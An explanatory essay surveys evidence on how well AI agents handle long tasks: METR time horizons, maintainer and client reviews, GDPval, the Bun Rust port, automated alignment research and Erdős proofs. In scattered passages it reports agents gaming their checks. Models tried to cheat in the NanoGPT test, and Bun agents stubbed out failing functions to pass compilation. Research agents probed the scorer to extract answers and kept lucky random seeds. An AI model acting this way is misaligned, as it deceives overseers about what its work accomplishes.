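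Lee's version of the objection is most likely to affect the slope. In a workplace, tasks depend on other tasks and on other people, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Lee expects these complications to matter more as tasks stretch to weeks and months. METR found similar growth rates on messy and tidy tasks, but nearly all of those tasks take less than a day or two, so if he is right, the finding won't hold for longer tasks. The horizon for real work would then grow more slowly than the measured one. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using companies' internal records, that this is already happening.

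A reviewer at emptysqua.re, who works at the database company MongoDB, would divide month-long tasks by whether the result can be reliably tested. He expects that within five years models will succeed half the time on tasks that can be, perhaps without becoming much larger. He is less sure about the rest of software work, where there is no such test and mistakes can have consequences.

Tasks with published solutions are another concern, because a model may have memorised the answers. Witkin could match 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 suite to METR's own ratings of this risk. Eleven of those families had public solutions, and ten more had public tasks but no public solutions. When METR removed the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by the equivalent of about three months' progress (at 131 days per doubling). METR still thinks the model's high scores on those tasks were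 probably real. Memorised answers would also make horizons appear to grow faster if newer models had seen more of them than older models.

### Succeeding half the time

After METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the chart. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a 50% success rate. The same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. A chart of 50% horizons doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI.

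He is right that the 80% horizon has room to grow. Claude Opus 4.6's was a little over an hour, so it would need nearly four more doublings to reach 16 hours. If each doubling took about four months, that would take until the middle of 2027. METR could therefore keep reporting 80% horizons for some time after 50% horizons could no longer be measured, though the 80% horizons are sensitive to the choice of curve and to a few failures on easy tasks.

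How useful a 50% success rate is in practice depends on how easily someone can check the work. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a job that would take an engineer 12 hours, and she can tell in one hour whether it has succeeded. If she does the job herself whenever the agent fails, she spends an average of seven hours instead of 12 (one hour of checking, plus half of 12). But if no one can tell good work from bad until it is in use, the same agent is close to useless for the job.

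METR responds that 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, Marcus's objection would apply to how long the horizons are, not how fast they grow. But METR is extrapolating, and Marcus points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons looks wider for Claude Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5, though the figures come from different task suites and statistical fits. If the gap keeps growing, reliable performance is improving more slowly than the headline chart implies.

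Marcus separately objects to assuming the slope will hold indefinitely, which he compares to a parent seeing a baby double in weight within months and expecting it to keep doubling until college. Energy, chips or the supply of problems with checkable answers could all run short. METR replies that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because the early part of one looks exponential and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. The data therefore can't rule out a later slowdown, and METR does not really claim otherwise in its reply.

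In the appendix to their paper, Kwa and colleagues give a reason the trend in time horizons could become faster than exponential. If an AI could one day do every task that human experts can, however long, with at least a 50% success rate, its 50% horizon would be infinite. An exponential trend is finite at every date, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before then.

### The choice of curve

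METR fits a separate slope for each model. When almost all of a model's results come from tasks it usually passes, the slope is hard to estimate, and a few failures on long tasks determine the 50% horizon METR reports. Suppose such a model succeeds 80% of the time on 1.5-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours with the slope of 0.46 from the earlier worked example, about 7.5 hours with a slope of 0.6, and about 23 hours with a slope of 0.35.

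In his March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry gave every model the same slope, so that only the horizon varied between models. This version predicted unseen results better than METR's standard method. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Barry had also tried fitting a more flexible curve to each model separately, but this didn't improve predictions. Nguyen and Fithian did improve them by using a flexible curve that all the models shared, and that curve is how they found the flat stretch.

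Although METR gives less weight to large task families, its basic calculation treats every run as independent evidence. Nguyen and Fithian call this "certainly wrong", because an agent's six attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, and similar tasks tend to have similar results. Their fuller model also corrects for this by giving each task its own difficulty, partly shared with the rest of its family, and allowing repeated runs to be correlated.

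None of this overturns the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. They note that the horizons are fitted without using release dates, so the method doesn't build the growth in. The modelling choices mostly affect the level of individual horizons, and they matter most for the strongest models. Those models are also the most recent, so a forecaster who fits a line through only the last few will get a somewhat different slope from each method.

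### Measuring improvement without a pass mark

A test with no highest score avoids the ceiling. METR used one such test, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 recorded improvements by volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup.

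METR used the contest to compare how much people and agents spend for the same gain. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and, separately, had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% increase in speed, much of it on ideas that failed. METR assumes $150 an hour and rounds the cost to $2,500 per 1%, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

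METR then set several models to work alone, starting from record 78, from March 2026. It allowed each run up to $10,000 for computing and the model itself. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same gain. The agent would achieve more than a person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. For example, an agent with a horizon of $3,300 would achieve about the same gain as a person with that sum, roughly 1.3%.

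The estimated horizons ran from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while people would have gained about 4% for the full $10,000. The agents were competitive at first but then largely stopped finding improvements. The models also tried to cheat several times. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of their ideas could in principle go into the project, but considered most of them adjustments to settings. He called one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one".

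A $3,300 horizon corresponds to about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate, which is surprisingly close to the time horizons of early 2026. I don't read much into the match, because the two metrics measure different things and the speedrun is a single task that experts had already optimised heavily.

METR tested no models released from summer 2026 onwards, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and the agents it tested worked without human help. People who choose well when to use an agent should do better than either people or agents alone, but METR says its earlier work found that the combination sometimes does worse than people alone. Settling this would take a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI.

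In a similar test by Anthropic, Claude tries to make a piece of training code run faster. An earlier model sped the code up about threefold, and a later one about 52-fold. This is real improvement on a test without a pass mark, but it doesn't mean that AI research is now 52 times as fast or that Claude is 17 times as useful.

The size of a speed-up depends on how slow the code was to begin with. The NanoGPT contestants made a program that took 45 minutes run 33 times as fast, while the best agent in METR's test started from their 78th record and gained 1.5%. Successive speed-ups also multiply, so a 52-fold gain is equivalent to between three and four threefold gains in a row.

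Even if a 52-fold speed-up is real, it applies only to the time the code spends running. If a 100-hour research project includes 20 hours of waiting for training runs, making the training three times as fast would shorten the project to about 87 hours, and making it 52 times as fast would shorten it to about 80. The whole project would go 1.15 times as fast in the first case and 1.24 times as fast in the second, because the other 80 hours of work wouldn't change.

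METR's update of 20 November 2026 addresses several objections to its older suite. Kinniment and colleagues assess public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and they include robustness checks and an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people. According to Newsroom America, some of the new tasks require judgement, and in one of them METR's researchers, rather than a program, score the agents' work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more open-ended tests but said that much more work was needed. The human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so METR can measure longer time horizons partly because it accepts more uncertainty about their absolute length.

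## Finished work judged by maintainers, clients and experts

Automatic tests check what code does, but the people who merge a change also have to maintain it, so they may reject it for missing documentation or duplicated code. Researchers have asked people to judge the finished work to find out how often this happens.

One task in METR's *Research Update* (2025) was to write a function that cuts a string without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store in several pieces. The project already had a function for counting these characters, and the maintainer's solution used it. The agent wrote a new helper function and added three input checks that the maintainer had left out. The maintainer's 26 tests mostly check the function's output, so they can't show whether it reuses existing code. A reviewer would notice the difference and might ask for a rewrite.

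METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, one per issue, and found none that a maintainer could have merged as delivered. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong.

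By comparing the agent's work with the maintainer's, METR's staff very roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole job.

### What maintainers turned down

METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. The reviewers were two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of those changes had passed the tests. Five models wrote the 296 changes: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

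These were small jobs, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. METR also made allowances for the agents by deleting stray debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. But the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, so they relied on METR's word that the tests had passed.

A rejection in this study meant that the maintainer requested changes, which on a live project would usually start a round of revision. Maintainers also reject some human-written changes, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, the acceptance rate for human-written changes. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The human rate comes from only 47 changes, so its true value could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put that model's adjusted score between 42% and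 62%. METR's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

On average, the models' test scores were 35 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before the adjustment and 24 points higher after it.

The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being ready to merge, on a percentage scale. When METR counted every change rated above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap shrank from 35 points to 24. So about a third of the gap came from rejected changes that needed only minor fixes, and the rest came from changes with more serious faults.

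The faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where a passing change didn't properly fix the problem. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though many of its failures were now only in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Claude models.

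METR also fitted time horizons to both sets of verdicts, using SWE-bench's own estimates of how long each fix takes a person.

| Model | 50% horizon, judged by tests | 50% horizon, judged by maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

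For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR puts the difference at about a factor of seven, or roughly a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The individual values are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks span a narrow range of lengths and the curves extend beyond it. Still, mergeable code will probably arrive noticeably later than the test-based trend implies.

It is much less clear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. Test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but the difference falls to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, if METR includes only models that led the benchmark at release. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

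Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request are written to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR's maintainers found this error far less often than tests passing bad work.

### Freelance projects and a client's standard

Maintainers know the code they review well, but the client who judges most paid work may care only about the finished product. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. Each project came with the brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. The projects had taken the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. They included architecture, animation, audio editing, product design and data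 analysis.

Three evaluators compared each AI product with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether it met the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or about six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 2.1%, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. The projects Manus passed were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 in total out of about $144,000 for all projects.

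Many of the failures were obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' products, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some had more than one fault. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did better at audio editing, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it sounds. Two people who each accepted 3% of the products at random would also agree 94% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI products get more complex.

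Scores have risen since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports mid-2026 scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The previous best was 4.2%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly different figure for Fable 5, 16.1%.

Part of the increase probably comes from a better setup. Agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center found that this helped, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

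A client would have turned down about five in six of Fable 5's products, even with a critic checking the work. The Center shows three of them in detail (a ring, an advertisement and a set of floor plans) and says none would count as finished work.

The Center also tried replacing its evaluators with a model judge. It set the judge's threshold using older models, whose work people had passed 3.3% of the time, and then ran the judge on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture should have shown was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to catch this, and current agents don't do that well. The judge ranked the AI models almost correctly, so it can be used to tell which one is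 better, but not to measure how much of their work a client could use.

### Professional tasks compared blind

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For the 220 public tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled human and AI work. Each comparison took more than an hour.

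The best model at the benchmark's launch was Claude Opus 4.1, made by a competitor of the benchmark's developer. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs its own adaptation of GDPval. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra took 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head results, and a 45-point gap means that Sol should beat Astra about 56% of the time. A newer model can therefore do worse on this kind of work, but the Elo gap can't be converted into a win rate against human experts.

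### Why one score is low and the other high

In February 2026, the top scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Scores were higher on GDPval even though a usable product loses there if the human's is slightly better, which makes its standard in one respect the stricter of the two. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the GPT-5 products that lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", just under half were "acceptable but subpar", and in the other 23% the second expert preferred the AI's work. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, experts would have considered at most about 18% of all its products unfit for use. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model failed more than 98% of the time.

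The kind of work seems to matter most. GDPval consists largely of research and writing tasks, which usually produce a document, a spreadsheet or slides. The Remote Labor Index favours 3D models, video and design, because its evaluators had to be able to inspect the work in a web viewer. Brand and Burnham point to the models' general weakness with images and sound, and to tools poorly suited to the projects.

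The Center for AI Safety's projects took humans longer than GDPval's tasks, 29 hours against seven, but length explains less of the difference in results than it might seem to. When the Center grouped its projects by human time, success rates were flat or slightly higher on the longer ones. A professional can quickly transcribe a piece of music that an agent can't, while some digital art takes a person hours and an agent minutes. The Center concluded that it could not calculate a time horizon for this work. On GDPval, by contrast, win rates fall as tasks get longer.

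Neither score is a good guide to software work. The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end development (the server side of an application) and any project that needs a team or conversation with the client. GDPval supplies all the necessary context in the request. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what was missing. In an office, a colleague would have to supply that context, either at the start or later as a correction.

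### The cost of checking and fixing

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what a success rate is worth when a person has to check the result. On the public tasks, an expert needs 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and wins 39% of the time. If the expert tries the model once and does the whole job herself whenever the model loses, the expected time is

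4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 alone is 90 times as fast as the expert, but an expert working with GPT-5 is only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. An expert working with GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, would have finished sooner without it.

The calculation understates the savings by assuming that she redoes every losing product, since many were usable, but it also leaves out the consequences of a dangerous mistake that nobody catches. Even if the model always won, she would spend 109 minutes checking, and the work would go about 3.6 times as fast. To save more time, she would have to review faster or trust the model enough to skip some reviews.

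No agent in these studies got to revise its work after a person commented on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the code-quality problems its maintainers found, and OpenAI's experiments partly support this. A general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its documents thoroughly eliminated black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs. The prompt and a few other changes, including picking the best of four attempts, raised the win rate by five percentage points. Such a prompt takes a person almost no effort because it works for every task, whereas telling an agent that it has solved the wrong problem requires someone who understands the problem.

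The reviewers may also have known whose work they were judging. On the Remote Labor Index, they always did, because the professional's product served as the reference. OpenAI removed model names from the files, but Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. METR's maintainers could have recognised an AI's style, or remembered a human-written change that was already in their project. A reviewer who distrusts AI might mark its work down, and an enthusiast might mark it up, so it's hard to say whether the scores are too high or too low.

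Age is a bigger problem for METR's study because the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. The best Claude score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.1% to 15.8% in under a year. Maintainers would probably accept more work from current models than METR's study implies, but the Index consists largely of design and video work, so its scores can't be used to estimate how much more.

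### Changes merged in public projects

Public repositories record decisions about code that people meant to use, and agents there can revise their work after feedback. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 agent-written changes merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026, in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. Half of the changes by OpenAI's Codex were merged within 11 minutes.

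GitHub doesn't record checks made on a developer's own computer, so the 44% is not the share of agents' work that went in unchecked. A developer who runs Claude Code locally can read the code and have it corrected twice before opening a pull request and merging it herself a few minutes later. GitHub would show no reviewer and no requested revisions, just as it would if she had merged the first draft without looking. Devin and GitHub Copilot can work from an assigned issue and open the pull request themselves, so more of the correction may happen in public. Differences in review rates between agents therefore partly reflect how people use them.

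The sample also contains only merged changes, so it can't show how many the projects rejected. Even a merge rate would need careful interpretation, since a project may close a good change because someone else fixed the bug first.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that only 4.5% of merged agent-written changes had a verified fix within 30 days, while METR's maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed their tests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the merged changes had already been accepted, often after corrections, whereas METR's maintainers saw first attempts. Many of the faults METR's maintainers objected to, such as duplicated code and missing documentation, would also never lead to a bug fix, because they slow later changes without making the program fail.

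## Large projects reported as done with little human help

Most of the jobs discussed so far would take a person less than a week. Developers also report much larger ones, including a rewrite that might have taken three engineers a year. In these case reports, people describe projects that worked, usually their own. Even when people wrote none of the code, they may have supplied a program to copy, a set of tests, a large budget and many hours of supervision.

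### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and its developers kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of the mistakes that cause these bugs. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, and he merged the result after 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner isn't a neutral source. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

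Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the decisions up as a guide. Agents then worked out and recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read over both documents and tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The agents worked in about 50 "workflows", most of them loops in which one agent did a piece of work, two others reviewed it for faults and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they noticed that the new code would free memory while another library was still using it.

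The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft of the rewrite took about two days and that none of it worked. Agents then cleared about 16,000 compiler errors and moved on to the failing tests. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days and stepped in when the process went wrong. About two minutes into the main run, agents sharing one copy of the code began undoing each other's work, so he had Claude change the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later, some agents made the code compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it. The port did not succeed unassisted, but each intervention changed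 how dozens of agents behaved, so one engineer could steer a change of a million lines.

Three engineer-years is about 6,000 hours, or 375 times the 16 hours above which METR distrusts its measurements. That doesn't mean the model has a 6,000-hour time horizon, because the work was divided among 1,448 files, at about four hours per file including debugging, and each piece had its own check. The agents weren't especially quick. If 64 of them had run for the full 11 days, they would have used nearly 17,000 hours of run time.

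### Why tests and a reference program help

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, independently of the language Bun itself is written in, so the same tests worked on the Rust version. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. An agent could also answer most questions about what the new code should do from the Zig program, whereas in ordinary development it would have to guess or ask a person.

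A calculation with invented figures shows how much it matters on a long job that tests catch errors. If an agent translates each of 1,448 files correctly 95% of the time, about 72 will be wrong after the first attempt. If the tests identify all the wrong ones, agents can redo them, and with up to four attempts per file there is a 99% chance that none is left. But if the tests miss one wrong file in ten, seven or eight will get through, and further attempts won't help because nobody knows which files to redo.

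Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and then broke), all since fixed. In one, a line that updated the list of files for live reloading sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs such a line in every build, but the Rust equivalent drops it from the version that users get. In another, an agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes.

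Liu (2026) objected two days after the merge that tests cover only known behaviour and that no person had read the whole codebase. The second point is hard to dispute, since reading a million lines in 11 days would mean reading 64 lines a minute without sleep. Sumner says he read a lot of the code beside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. But those agents were also Claude, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns, about AI safety research, that models with the same weights and training may make correlated mistakes. Hiding the coding agent's reasoning from the reviewer removes one source of bias, but both may still miss the same errors.

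Sumner says Claude Code has run on the Rust port of Bun since 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program. Anthropic reports that its developers, working individually, migrated ten code packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines in one month. This makes it less likely that Bun was a fluke, but calculating a success rate would require knowing how many migrations developers abandoned. Every migration also starts from a working program, which developers building a new product don't have.

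### Research with a score to improve

In a research project from April 2026, Anthropic gave agents a score to improve instead of a test suite to pass. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used small open models for both roles and measured how much of the gap between them each method recovered:

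gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scored 60% and a student trained on correct answers scored 80%, a method that got the student to 70% would recover half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared what they learned on a forum. They had about seven times as many working hours as the two researchers, who put in 112 hours between them assuming eight-hour days, and they could build on the researchers' code.

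People chose the problem, the models, the data and the scoring rubric, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction. In a comparison run without assigned directions, the agents converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. So a small amount of human direction measurably improved the results, though less than writing the methods would have.

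The agents also exploited the scoring. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some changed the answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained from many random starting points and kept whichever result happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers recommend testing such methods on entirely separate data. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics and coding datasets, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code.

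When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was only 0.5 points, which could have been noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results vanished in production. That somewhat overstates the failure, because Wen and colleagues tested a method that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, not the one that had recovered 97%. They also suspect that they extracted the larger model's preferences poorly. Still, an improvement on small models is much less useful to a developer if nobody can reproduce it on the models the developer sells.

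Anthropic's August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering agreement with the user. For each behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find ways to train it out of a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. People chose and validated the benchmarks and kept one for each behaviour hidden from the agents, which gave better protection against gaming than the April project had. The top-ranked methods beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

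For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, since the 28 researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical random error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high.

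In August, unlike in April, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own. This may be because the agents all began by surveying the published research, so they already had many human ideas to draw on.

The selected methods lowered the models' scores on following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. All ten still passed the automatic check for lost abilities, because a test of that size can't reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because agents re-ran the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance, but none of these became a reported result.

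Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to production conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, that had not yet received most of its safety training. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version. That is impressive for one agent-led project, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the gap on other measures could be wider.

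### How much of a discovery came from people

Laboratory experiments provide a physical check that agents can't easily game. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets, with little human involvement after a detailed initial prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked, but the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside companies made and tested the proteins, and that Anthropic considers a 10 to 15% success rate typical for the field. Anthropic reported the targets on which the designs failed as well as the successes, which makes the result more informative than a single success story. Many of the targets were standard ones, which made the results easier to compare, but they had also already been studied extensively.

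It can be much harder to tell what people contributed to a discovery. Suppose a laboratory studies a family of proteins for years and gives its unpublished findings to an agent, which then works out what one of the proteins does. An announcement that the agent made the discovery in two days would be right about the run time but would leave out most of the human work. The discovery could still be real and important, but it would be weak evidence that an agent can make a similar one from a general request.

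OpenAI's main example is in mathematics. In August it announced that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had made advances on ten long-standing problems. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*, Astra did the mathematical reasoning, researchers turned its output into papers, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean can verify every step, so readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and to judge whether the result matters.

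Rewriting a proof in Lean can be a large software project. An earlier OpenAI result, on a problem about distances between points in the plane, had an 18-page proof that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, more than the Bun port added. Most of that length came from one deep theorem that Lean's standard library lacked. With Lean, as with the tests for Bun, the agent can find out immediately whether a step has failed, so it can keep working for a long time without a person checking each step.

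Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many, what the failures cost or how much guidance people gave. Ten solutions would be a mathematical achievement whether they came from 12 attempts or 1,000, but an engineer or a mathematician deciding whether to rely on the model would plan very differently in each case.

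### Counting the failures

A well-documented case report can show that agents are able to do something under stated conditions, but not how often they succeed, because people choose which cases to report after seeing the results. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point about AI results in his field: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) responded in *FrontierMath Erdős* with a test in which they fixed the problems and the budget in advance.

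Thomas Bloom keeps a public catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He picked the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from those still open in August 2026, which gave 68 statements for models to prove or disprove in Lean. Each model had one attempt at each statement, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could use mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but had no internet access or human guidance. A separate program checked that the model had proved exactly the right statement and hadn't assumed the answer.

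Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Two successes are too few to estimate GPT-6 Astra's success rate precisely. If the problems were a random sample, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

The success rate depends heavily on which problems the testers choose. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project, First Proof, whose problems came from mathematicians who had already found short proofs but not published them. Together, four AI systems got passing grades on seven of the ten problems. The low score on the Erdős problems may also understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes writing the proof in Lean.

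Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. These attempts and the original run together produced solutions to five of the 68 problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

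Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so those two successes in the original run weren't luck. Its 172 attempts at other problems all failed. The 3% average therefore reflects reliable success on a few problems, not a 3% chance on each. Repeated attempts have so far not helped with most of the others.

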